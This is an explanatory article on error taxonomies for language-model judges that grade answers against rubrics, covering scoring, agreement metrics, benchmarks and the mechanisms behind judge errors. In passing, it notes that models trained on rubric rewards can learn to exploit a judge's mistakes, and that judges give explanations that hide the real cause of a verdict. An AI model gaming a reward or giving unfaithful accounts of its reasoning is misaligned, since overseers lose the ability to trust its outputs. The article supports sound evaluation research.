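# Error taxonomies for automated judges that grade language models against rubrics

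## How rubric grading works and what counts as a judge error

Rubric grading is a way to mark a language model's output against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A second language model, the judge, reads the output and returns a verdict of met or not met for each criterion. A short program then turns the verdicts into a score. Developers use rubric grading for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice, research reports and role-play, where paying people to mark every answer would be slow and expensive.

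A judge may wrongly accept a list that is out of order, or mark an answer down for omitting something that wasn't required. An error taxonomy sorts such mistakes by the kind of criterion involved and by the faulty step that led to the wrong verdict. Most work on these taxonomies dates from 2025 and 2026.

### One grading from start to finish

Suppose a company's chatbot is set up to speak as a retired ship's captain. A user mentions having read *Moby-Dick* and asks for novels about the sea. A few messages later the user asks for a final list of four, oldest first, with one sentence on each. The chatbot replies in character and lists *Treasure Island* (1883), *Lord Jim* (1900), *Captains Courageous* (1897) and *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952). The rubric for this conversation has five criteria, each with a weight.

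| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list runs from oldest to newest | +5 | not met | met |
| The answer keeps the voice of a retired ship's captain | +4 | met | met |
| The answer leaves out the book the user has already read | +6 | met | met |
| Each book has one sentence of description | +3 | met | met |
| The answer gives away the ending of a book | −4 | not met | not met |

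The criteria require different kinds of work. To check the order, the judge has to compare four dates. For the persona criterion, it needs a sense of how such a captain would talk, and for the criterion about the book already read, it has to return to the user's first message.

For each criterion, the judge receives the instruction, the answer and the criterion, and returns a yes or a no. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) print their prompts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The prompt for research reports requires the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning, to answer "no" if the report covers the criterion only in part, and to add a short justification. For coding agents, which edit software over many steps, the judge reads the whole trajectory, including every message, tool call and tool result. These trajectories average 49,400 tokens (words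 or parts of words). Some pipelines put all the criteria into one request to save money, while others send a separate request for each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the AI-written medical summaries in Google's search results, sent 41,180 criteria for 3,474 summaries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one at a time.

The last step is arithmetic. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, uses weights between −10 and 10, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out its scoring rule:

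score = (sum of the weights of all criteria with the verdict "met") ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

With correct verdicts, the captain's answer earns 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 points out of a possible 18, or 72%. The judge got one of its five verdicts wrong by accepting the misordered list, so the program reports 18 out of 18, or 100%.

Under the HealthBench rule, an answer's total can be negative, whereas *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, raises negative totals to zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also gives credit for each penalised behaviour the answer avoids, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The captain's answer would then earn its earlier 13 points plus 4 for giving away no endings, which makes 17 out of 22, or 77%.

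Negative weights also reverse the effect of a mistake. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain from looking at a phone. The rubric gives 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and subtracts 5 for failing to advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as headaches or tingling get worse. An answer "meets" this second criterion by leaving the advice out, so a judge that wrongly returns "met" lowers the score.

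### From whole-answer scores to separate criteria

Early automated judges gave one mark to the whole answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions and had GPT-4 mark each reply out of 10. They also asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, its choices matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. That result did much to justify automated judging, but it concerned overall preference. Zheng and colleagues noted that they had merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number, which means that a 6 out of 10 does not show which of them was lacking.

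*InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) instead splits its 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, yields separate questions about the number of reviews, their length and the split between positive and negative. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no". The score is the unweighted share of questions answered "yes".

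Splitting the instruction made human markers more consistent. Three experts marked answers to 50 of the instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. Their agreement on which of two models had done better rose from 0.28 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise may come from familiarity, because the experts always did the question-by-question marking second. Qin and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4 (March 2023 version), which matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time. GPT-4's marking cost $19.40, against $1,416 for the experts.

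HealthBench used the approach on a much larger scale in 2025. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues. The paper traces the idea of a rubric to educational measurement and calls yes-or-no criteria like these "atomic". For an atomic criterion, the judge decides only whether the answer does something, not how well it does it.

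Benchmarks are still the most visible use of rubric verdicts, but the verdicts now also serve as rewards in training. The model being trained writes answers to a prompt, the judge checks them against the rubric, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit the judge's habitual mistakes. Peng and colleagues list two further uses, filtering training data and monitoring models in use. A single verdict may then determine whether a document stays in a dataset or whether anyone investigates an agent's behaviour.

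### Wrong passes, wrong fails and how to count them

Testing a judge means comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts that people or a panel of stronger models have agreed are correct. The comparison can go wrong in two ways.

A wrong pass, or false positive, is a verdict of "met" on an unmet criterion. Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention the rule itself. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the secret rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and the judge wrongly answers "yes" because the assistant didn't reveal the key. A wrong fail, or false negative, is a verdict of "not met" on a met criterion. For example, a judge might decide that a response doesn't sound like a captain because it lacks nautical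 slang, even though the rubric doesn't require slang.

Suppose a test contains 100 criteria, and the answers meet 80 of them.

| | Judge returns "met" | Judge returns "not met" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 76 | 4 (wrong fails) | 80 |
| Criterion not met | 10 (wrong passes) | 10 | 20 |

The judge is right on 86 of the 100 criteria, so its accuracy is 86%. A judge that always returned "met" would reach 80%, because 80 of the criteria are met. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The judge is right on 76 of the 80 met criteria (95%) and 10 of the 20 unmet ones (50%), so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. The judge that always returns "met" gets 50%.

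Real test sets can be just as lopsided. In the coding half of RuVerBench, a test set built by Peng and colleagues, the trajectories meet 698 of 843 criteria, so a judge that always returned "met" would be 83% accurate. In the research-report half, most criteria are unmet (984 of 1,615). Raw accuracy is hardly comparable between the two halves, which is why Peng and colleagues rank judges by balanced accuracy.

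Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way. It takes the agreement between two labellers and subtracts what they would reach by chance, given how often each of them returns "met":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the worked example, 80% of the reference labels and 86% of the judge's verdicts are "met". By chance, both would be "met" in 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of cases and both "not met" in 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8%, so expected agreement is 71.6%. Observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. Researchers often report kappa for their human annotators too. The two groups who labelled RuVerBench agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. Their agreement is only slightly higher than in the worked example, but their kappa is much higher because the test set has nearly equal numbers of met and unmet criteria,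 so the groups would agree by chance only about half the time.

### Disagreements that are not judge errors

A mismatch between a verdict and a reference label can come from random variation rather than a fault worth classifying. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same judge may return "met" on one run and "not met" on the next. Peng and colleagues ran six judges repeatedly on the coding criteria and found that the overall score typically moved by between 0.25 and 1.08 percentage points from run to run. The judge that varied most, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, had a balanced accuracy of 74.0% in June 2026, so chance variation explains very little of its 26-point shortfall from 100%. Individual verdicts may flip more often than these figures suggest, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Taking a majority vote over several runs helped, but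 most of the gain came within three to five votes. A taxonomy mainly covers the mistakes that remain after voting, which are the ones the judge makes consistently.

The criterion may also be at fault. Qin and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that has to be "helpful", a word markers will not easily agree on. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including one that required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. No verdict on such a criterion is clearly right, so a better judge would not help.

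The reference label can also be wrong. Peng and colleagues compared their annotators' original labels for the coding trajectories with the final ones and found a balanced accuracy of 94.8% for the hired team and 86.2% for the internal team. The best judge on the same material, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 89.4% in June 2026. If a judge of that quality disagrees with a single annotator's label, somebody should reread the trajectory before counting the disagreement as a judge error. Labels from a panel of models need the same caution. Mahmoud and colleagues, who use such a panel, call it a stronger reference but "not ground truth".

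A developer who finds a mismatch between the judge's verdict and the label should run the judge again, check the criterion for ambiguity and recheck the label. A wrong verdict that persists after these checks counts as a judge error for the purposes of a taxonomy.

### Why one accuracy figure does not show what to fix

A second judge, tested on the same 100 criteria, makes no wrong passes but 14 wrong fails, so its accuracy is also 86%. Stricter instructions might improve the first judge but would probably make the second worse. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two, at 72.5% for the first and 91.25% for the second, but like accuracy, it does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge that caught every unmet criterion but recognised only 45% of the met ones would also score 72.5%.

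Errors in practice can be very one-sided. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges in May 2026 against the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, agreed with the panel on 61.9% of criteria. Wrong passes made up 37.1% of all its verdicts and wrong fails 1.0%. Its problem is leniency, and the figure of 61.9% gives no hint of that. (These percentages are shares of all verdicts. Other papers divide wrong passes by the number of unmet criteria, which gives a much larger number: in the worked example, 50% instead of 10%.)

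An overall figure also averages over different types of criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 71.2% of criteria overall, but on 79.0% of those about style and tone and only 61.3% of those about order. A developer who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to look at ordering. Judges with similar overall accuracy can also make different errors. In June 2026, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 had almost the same balanced accuracy on research reports, at 91.4% and 91.5%. However, GLM-5.1 led by 90.2% to 86.4% on criteria about reasoning, and GPT-5.4 led by 93.3% to 91.0% on criteria about numbers and dates. They also compared the mistakes of three leading judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on research reports the sets of mistakes overlapped by only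 16.1% on average. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore mostly replace its errors with different ones.

Even a separate figure for each criterion type doesn't show why the judge made an error. The judge that accepted the captain's misordered list may have misread a date, or it may have noticed that every title had a year beside it and never compared the years. These are different error mechanisms and need different repairs. A program that extracts and sorts the dates would do the comparison for the judge, but it wouldn't help a judge that misreads the dates.

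## How judge errors are collected, labelled and sorted

Researchers sort wrong verdicts by criterion type, direction, error mechanism and the amount of context the decision needs. A case that Peng and colleagues published in June 2026 illustrates all four. The criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a new file and then edited it without reading it in between. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, treated the file's contents as already available to the agent and returned "met", but the reference label is "not met".

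| Way of sorting | Where this verdict falls | What the sorter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion type | Task | The text of the criterion |
| Direction | Wrong pass | A reference label |
| Error mechanism | The judge allowed an exception that the criterion does not contain | Evidence of how the judge reached its verdict |
| Context needed | The sequence of tool calls in the trajectory | The criterion and the material it refers to |

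A developer can record each criterion's type before running any judge and use it to decide which judge or prompt should handle that criterion. However, a criterion can fit more than one type. Peng and colleagues put this case under "task", their category for requested behaviour and code changes, although it would also fit "tools" or "rules". A low score on one type may therefore depend on how someone classified the criteria.

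The direction of an error takes the least judgement to assign, and over many cases it shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. It does not show the cause, because a judge that didn't notice the edit and a judge that noticed but excused it would both produce a wrong pass.

Developers can sort errors by the context each decision needs, which may be a single sentence, the whole answer, the earlier conversation or a complete trajectory. This shows them what material the judge must receive and whether errors are more common where the evidence is scattered. But a judge can make a mistake on a long record for reasons other than its length. In the file-editing case, the judge noticed that the file was new but misapplied the criterion.

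The mechanism is the best guide to a fix, but it is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence is usually the judge's own explanation of its verdict.

### RubricEval: labels from a panel of judges

Measuring how often each kind of error occurs requires a large collection of verdicts with reference labels. Pan and colleagues built one, RubricEval (March 2026), mostly with models. They started from 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria in six existing benchmarks, all of which people had written or checked. For each instruction, one of nine open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters wrote the answer. The failures in RubricEval are the models' own mistakes, whereas some earlier test sets used answers that researchers had deliberately mismatched with the instruction. Models stronger than these nine may fail in subtler ways.

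The reference labels come from a three-stage procedure:

1. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) check all the criteria for an answer in a single request. Pan and colleagues discard every criterion on which the four agree.
2. The same judges check each disputed criterion separately and explain their verdicts. If they now agree, their verdict becomes the reference label and the case joins the easy subset, which has 2,034 cases.
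3. If they still disagree, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, act as meta-judges. They read the four explanations and return verdicts of their own. If the two match, the case joins the hard subset, which has 1,452 cases. Otherwise it drops out.

This leaves 3,486 cases, about a sixth of the original criteria. GPT-5.1 then assigned each criterion to one of 13 types in four groups.

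| Group | Criterion type | Example of what a criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Content inclusion | A recommended length of stay for each destination |
| | Content exclusion | No use of the letter "e" |
| | Topic scope | Four questions related to Greek mythology |
| Form | Quantity limit | At least three clues cited in each explanation |
| | Format structure | The layout of a travel video script |
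| | Ordering sequence | A list that runs from oldest to newest |
| Quality | Quality requirements | A clear meaning in every sentence |
| | Conditional logic | An error message if the question has no answer |
| | Task completion | Every instance of one phrase replaced by another |
| Style | Style and tone | A friendly tone throughout |
| | Language and linguistics | Only the future tense |
| | Multi-turn coherence | Two earlier messages combined into one |
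| | Role and persona | The manner of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl |

GPT-5.1 received the source benchmark's own category as a hint where one existed. Pan and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen the same types. Each criterion gets only one type, so some overlaps are not recorded. The Greek mythology example also contains a number, so if a judge miscounted the questions, the error would be counted under "topic scope". Multi-turn coherence is in the style group, although it is distinctive for the context it needs, and an average for the whole group would mix it with tone and grammar.

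### What RubricEval's labels and scores can support

Pan and colleagues tested their labelling methods on 506 cases with human verdicts. Two annotators independently labelled 253 cases on which judges had disagreed, and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4.1 then made a minimal edit to each answer to reverse the correct verdict, and annotators checked the edits.

When the four judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time. On disputed cases, a majority vote of the four was 69.5% accurate, and o3 alone was 79.9% accurate. Using the two meta-judges and requiring both to agree raised accuracy on disputed cases to 85.4%. This roughly halves the error rate of a majority vote, which justifies the extra stage.

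The finished labels matched human verdicts somewhat less often than expected from these figures. If unanimous labels were 96.6% accurate and meta-judge labels 85.4% accurate across the benchmark, about 92% of all labels would match. When two annotators checked a random sample of 160 cases, 85.0% matched (kappa 0.702). The sample's margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The edited answers may have made the earlier test easier, because GPT-4.1 aimed each edit at one criterion, and a failure created this way could be easier to spot than a natural one. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four judges. The annotators may have caused some of the mismatches by making mistakes, and Pan and colleagues report cases in which they found the automated label more objective.

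Wrong labels make a high score harder to interpret. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a judge that always reached the right verdict would score about 85%. A judge could score 95% only by reproducing many of the labelling errors. On the hard subset, o3 came first in March 2026 with a balanced accuracy of 84.8%, about what a faultless judge would score at that error rate.

Every label in that subset matches a verdict that o3 gave as a meta-judge. When o3 is tested on the subset, it is therefore scored against its own earlier verdicts, although it no longer has the four explanations to read. How much this helps is unclear, since DeepSeek-R1, the other meta-judge, reached only 73.6% balanced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in the labelling, came second with 83.0%, less than two points behind o3. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria,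 Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead of o3, by 79.5% to 79.1%. Because o3 helped produce the labels, its lead in balanced accuracy is too small to rank it above Gemini 3 Pro.

The four original judges face the opposite bias. A case enters the hard subset only after they have disagreed on it twice, so at least one of them contradicts the label each time. Their average accuracy on these cases in the second round therefore cannot exceed 75%. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55.7% on the hard subset and GPT-4.1 had 63.1%. Both figures partly reflect how Pan and colleagues chose the cases.

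Selection also affects the easy subset, because Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which four judges agreed at the outset, which removed most of the straightforward ones. This makes sense for a test meant to separate good judges from weak ones, but the results are not everyday error rates. If a judge with GPT-4o's score of 71.2% (March 2026) were right on 97% of the discarded criteria, its accuracy on the full collection would be about 93%. The selection also skews the mix of types towards those on which the four judges tended to disagree.

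RubricEval also cannot reveal mistakes that all four judges made together in the first stage, because those cases were discarded. Other work suggests that shared mistakes are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper and faster kind of model and found that both made mistakes in the same places. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the scoring guidelines of three benchmarks without access to human labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people.

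In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 labels in each field. Each model alone had a macro-F1 between 79.4% and 81.3%. When a criterion counted as unmet only if all three models rejected it, the panel's macro-F1 was 80.5% in medicine and 80.3% in science, no better than that of the best single model.

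Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judges on research reports had a low overlap of 16.1%, but this is still more than chance would produce. The judges were wrong on only about 5% to 9% of criteria, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been no more than about 9%. A varied panel still catches many of its members' individual mistakes.

### RuVerBench: labels from people

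Peng and colleagues had people label all 2,458 cases in RuVerBench (June 2026). They tested four professional annotation teams on research reports and five on coding trajectories, then hired the most accurate team for each. The coding annotators had to understand Python, Linux and tool calls, and some trajectories ran to 180 turns. An internal group labelled every case again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.808), and Peng and colleagues rechecked the roughly 235 on which they differed. The labelling took about 500 hours, which they value at $24,500, or roughly $10 a case.

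RuVerBench did not use judge disagreement to choose its cases, so accuracy on it is closer to what a developer would see in ordinary use, at least for these two tasks. Besides ambiguous criteria, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. A judge that tends to accept half-met requirements would therefore have fewer chances to do so here than on an unfiltered rubric. The human labelling could also miss errors, since nobody rechecked the cases on which both groups had made the same mistake.

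RuVerBench has eight categories: format, numbers, logic and facts for research reports, and task, planning, tools and rules for coding agents. Peng and colleagues assigned categories by the ability a judge needs, whereas RubricEval's types describe what the criterion asks for. A criterion requiring a report to give the correct year of a treaty would probably count as content inclusion in RubricEval and as numbers in RuVerBench. RuVerBench's categories are also broader, with none specifically for order or persona, so a developer worried about either would learn little from the category scores.

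The annotators followed nine written rules. Each prohibits a specific way of reaching a wrong label, and together they nearly form a taxonomy of error mechanisms.

| Rule for annotators | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use only the material supplied and add no requirements | Failing an answer for something the criterion never asked for |
| Accept paraphrases | Failing an answer because it lacks a keyword |
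| Fail an answer that covers the topic but omits a required detail | Passing an answer because it is on the right subject |
| Require every mandatory condition | Passing an answer that meets one condition out of several |
| Apply exact formats, numbers, dates and tool specifications strictly | Passing a near miss |
| Judge what the agent did | Passing an agent that only announced a plan |
| Consider the whole answer or trajectory | Deciding from one passage when others matter |
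| Require positive evidence | Passing an answer because no violation is visible |
| Flag unclear cases | Guessing |

Judges make the same mistakes. One criterion required a table row about a study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B broke the rule about required details by passing a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 erred in the other direction. It failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for copied public code because the answer had not explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard. Both examples date from June 2026.

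The judges never saw the nine rules. Peng and colleagues gave them shorter, less specific prompts based on the source benchmarks' grading code, so some of the judge errors counted in RuVerBench may be reasonable readings of a looser instruction. Other projects use different rules. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows a criterion to be met implicitly through context or tone, and it offers a third verdict for cases with too little evidence. The grading prompt used by Mahmoud and colleagues requires only one example from a list that begins with "such as" or "including". An answer that hints at a safety warning without stating it could pass under *Autorubric* and fail under RuVerBench without either judge making a mistake. Error rates from two test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets have comparable labelling rules.

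### Many errors or a high error rate

Once each case has a type, errors can be counted by type, but the type with the most errors may not have the highest error rate if the types differ in size. Suppose a test contains 1,000 criteria about content and 100 about citations, and the judge gets 150 of the content criteria and 25 of the citation criteria wrong. Content has six times as many errors but a lower error rate, 15% compared with 25% for citations.

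Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. Their benchmark, one of the sources for RuVerBench, has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The criteria fall into six categories: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect even though the question doesn't ask for it, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Sharma and colleagues compared nine experts' verdicts on 303 reports with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

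Implicit requirements accounted for most of the mismatches between judges and experts, largely because the rubrics contain many of them. When Sharma and colleagues divided the mismatches in each category by its size, references and synthesis had slightly higher mismatch rates. They suggest that judges may struggle to decide what counts as an adequate reference or argument. Mandatory criteria, which an answer must meet to be acceptable, had a lower mismatch rate than optional ones.

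A developer who wants to make this benchmark's scores more accurate should start with implicit requirements, where most of the mismatches are. For someone writing a new rubric with many criteria about citations, the mismatch rate within each category matters more, because the new rubric will have its own mix of categories.

### Finding the mechanism behind a wrong verdict

Comparing labels shows an error's type and direction, but identifying its mechanism requires evidence about the judge's reasoning. Peng and colleagues read the justifications that leading judges had given for their wrong verdicts and compared them with the annotators' reasons. The two main mechanisms they identified were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements. Close reading is slow, but it can reveal something unexpected, such as the invented exception for new files. Peng and colleagues do not report how often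 each mechanism occurred.

Mahmoud and colleagues automated the work in May 2026 and applied it to 53,447 wrong passes from four training runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation for "met" and three panel judges' explanations for "not met". They told it to write one sentence beginning "The verifier failed because it", without mentioning the subject matter. Otherwise, sentences about diabetes would have clustered together, whatever had gone wrong. Clustering produced three families of mechanism with two variants each. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then assigned every sentence to a variant or to "other".

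Working at this scale has drawbacks. GPT-5.4 was not given the answer that the judges had graded, so it could not check whether an explanation described the answer correctly. It was also one of the three panel judges, so it was diagnosing verdicts it had already rejected. The collection contains only criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and that all three panel members rejected, so a taxonomy built from it leaves out wrong fails, however common they are.

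Agreement between people sorting the same errors is easier to test. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters independently assigned 30 wrong verdicts to seven root causes. They had the task, the correct outcome, the trajectory, the judges' reasoning and written definitions of the categories. They agreed on 29 of the 30 (kappa 0.957), which the paper attributes to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. With only 30 cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%. Agreement also doesn't prove that the category is the real cause, because a judge's misleading explanation may well mislead two careful readers in the same way.

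Judges' explanations can be misleading. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between pairs of answers and give a reason. They attached invented labels to the answers, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but almost never on creative writing.

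Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use "rationalisation" to mean an explanation that persuades people but cites features that did not cause the decision. They showed judges pairs of summaries, each written by a language model or an older program, and labelled the sources correctly, falsely or not at all. Where false labels left the verdict unchanged, they measured how much the wording of the explanation changed. Labels and meaningless badges changed the explanations substantially. A judge's explanation can therefore depend on something irrelevant even when its verdict is stable.

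In both experiments, judges compared two texts, and the judges in the first are now old. A yes-or-no verdict on a narrow criterion leaves less room for irrelevant preferences, so the problem may be smaller in rubric grading. It still affects how much a taxonomy of mechanisms can establish. If an irrelevant date had swayed a judge, clustering its explanations would produce categories such as "accepted a vague statement", but none for dates.

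A stronger test changes only the suspected cause. For the file-editing case, a researcher could alter the trajectory so that the file already existed before the agent started. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview returned "not met", the invented exception would credibly explain its original verdict. If it still returned "met", it more likely overlooked the missing read step and added the exception afterwards.

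## Criteria about order, counts and format

A judge's own explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a wrong verdict. Better evidence is available for criteria about order, counts and format, because checking them takes a few definite steps. A person can work through the same steps to find where the judge went wrong, and a program can often do some of them.

### What the judge has to do

To check that a list runs from oldest to newest, a judge has to:

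1. find the items in the list and ignore anything else the answer mentions;
2. extract the attribute that determines the order, here the year of publication;
3. compare each item with the one after it;
4. apply the direction stated in the criterion.

The retired captain's list of sea novels has four items and therefore three neighbouring pairs.

| Neighbouring pair | Years | Older book first? |
|---|---|---|
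| *Treasure Island*, *Lord Jim* | 1883, 1900 | yes |
| *Lord Jim*, *Captains Courageous* | 1900, 1897 | no |
| *Captains Courageous*, *The Old Man and the Sea* | 1897, 1952 | yes |

The list fails the criterion if even one pair is reversed. It still looks sorted because the oldest book comes first, the newest comes last, and the reversed books are only three years apart. A judge that checks only the two ends or the general upward trend will wrongly pass it.

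Mistakes can happen at the other steps too. Suppose the list were in the right order and the captain ended with a remark about *Moby-Dick* (1851). A judge that took the remark for a fifth item would see the years drop from 1952 to 1851 and wrongly fail the answer. Or suppose the answer misprinted the year of *Lord Jim* as 1896. The printed years would then be in order but the real ones would not, and the criterion doesn't specify which to use. A judge can also make a mistake and still return the right verdict. If it misread the direction as newest to oldest, it would reject the captain's list because 1883 comes before 1900, and the verdict would be counted as correct when measuring accuracy.

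For a count, the judge decides what counts as one item, finds all the items, adds them up and compares the total with an exact number, a minimum or a maximum. Language models are often weak at adding up the items. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them, and that its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the limit is 50 words, an estimate is good enough to reject a 300-word answer but not a 52-word one.

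To check a response's format, the judge has to know which features the format requires and look for each one. JSON, a notation for structured data, has a strict grammar, so one missing bracket makes the response invalid. A "travel video script", one of the formats in RubricEval, has no agreed list of features. The judge has to supply its own list, and it adds a requirement if it fails a script for lacking scene timings that nobody asked for.

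### How accurate judges are

In March 2026, Pan and colleagues broke down the accuracy of four judges by criterion type. The figures are plain accuracies, in percent, on cases on which other judges had disagreed.

| Criterion type | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Quantity | 68.7 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Format | 66.8 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
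| All 13 types | 71.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

GPT-4o (November 2024 version) did worst on order out of the 13 types, but this weakness was specific to that model. Order was the best type for both o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-235B also did better on order than overall.

The four order percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts out of 75, so the row may cover as few as 75 cases. If so, GPT-4o's 61.3% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and chance could explain why it is below GPT-4o's overall accuracy. The gap between GPT-4o and the other judges is too large to be chance. Of the 75 cases, o3-mini would have been right on 21 more than GPT-4o, and gpt-oss-120b on 25 more. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and this probably helps with a check that involves many small comparisons. Four judges are too few to be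 sure, especially as Pan and colleagues asked all of them to give reasons before the verdict.

Pan and colleagues also call format "consistently difficult across all judges", but their figures only partly support this. Compared with their overall accuracy, GPT-4o was 4.4 points less accurate on format, Qwen3-235B 1.6 points less and gpt-oss-120b 0.1 points less, while o3-mini was more accurate (84.9% against 81.4%). All four judges did score lower on format than their average for "form", the group that also contains order and quantity. But o3-mini's average for form was 87.3%, well above its overall accuracy, so a format score below that average is hardly a sign of difficulty.

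The newer judges that Peng and colleagues tested on research reports in June 2026 graded format accurately. Of the 18 judges tested, 17 had a balanced accuracy above 90% on format, and 12 exceeded 90% on numbers, a category that covers counts, dates and numerical limits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, scored 49.7% on format, no better than guessing.

Newer models explain only part of the difference between RuVerBench and RubricEval. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 93.9% on format criteria in RuVerBench and 86.1% in RubricEval. Only one of these figures is a balanced accuracy, but RubricEval's focus on disputed criteria probably matters more. A developer whose format criteria are clear can expect results closer to RuVerBench's.

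A judge that grades format well may grade counts less well. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on format but 85.0% on numbers. The test has no category for order, so it does not show whether the newer judges still make GPT-4o's mistakes.

### What a program can decide

A program can compare four years or count 50 words without error, but it is harder to give it the right years and define what counts as a word.

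| Criterion | What a program can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has at most 50 words | Count the words | A definition of a word |
| The answer is valid JSON | Check the whole criterion | The start and end of the JSON |
| The list runs from oldest to newest | Compare the years | The items and the right year for each |
| Each explanation cites at least three clues | Compare the total with three | A reader who can recognise a clue |
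| The answer is laid out as a travel video script | Look for surface signs such as scene headings | An agreed list of features |

The last two criteria, both from RubricEval, mostly require interpretation, even though they look mechanical. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with rules, which would help with JSON but do little for the video script.

Even simple units need a definition. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with 36 kinds of requirement and used programs for every verdict. Her instructions define a word as anything between two spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. A dash with a space on each side also counts as a word, which few readers would expect. Her programs treat the numbers at the start of list items as integers, so a numbered list breaks a rule against digits. Programs that split text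 into sentences find none in a JSON answer and fail it. Vasileva avoided these clashes by never combining such requirements in one prompt, but people who write ordinary rubrics don't usually screen for them. Similarly, a program that identifies sections by their heading marks will miss a section whose title is only in bold.

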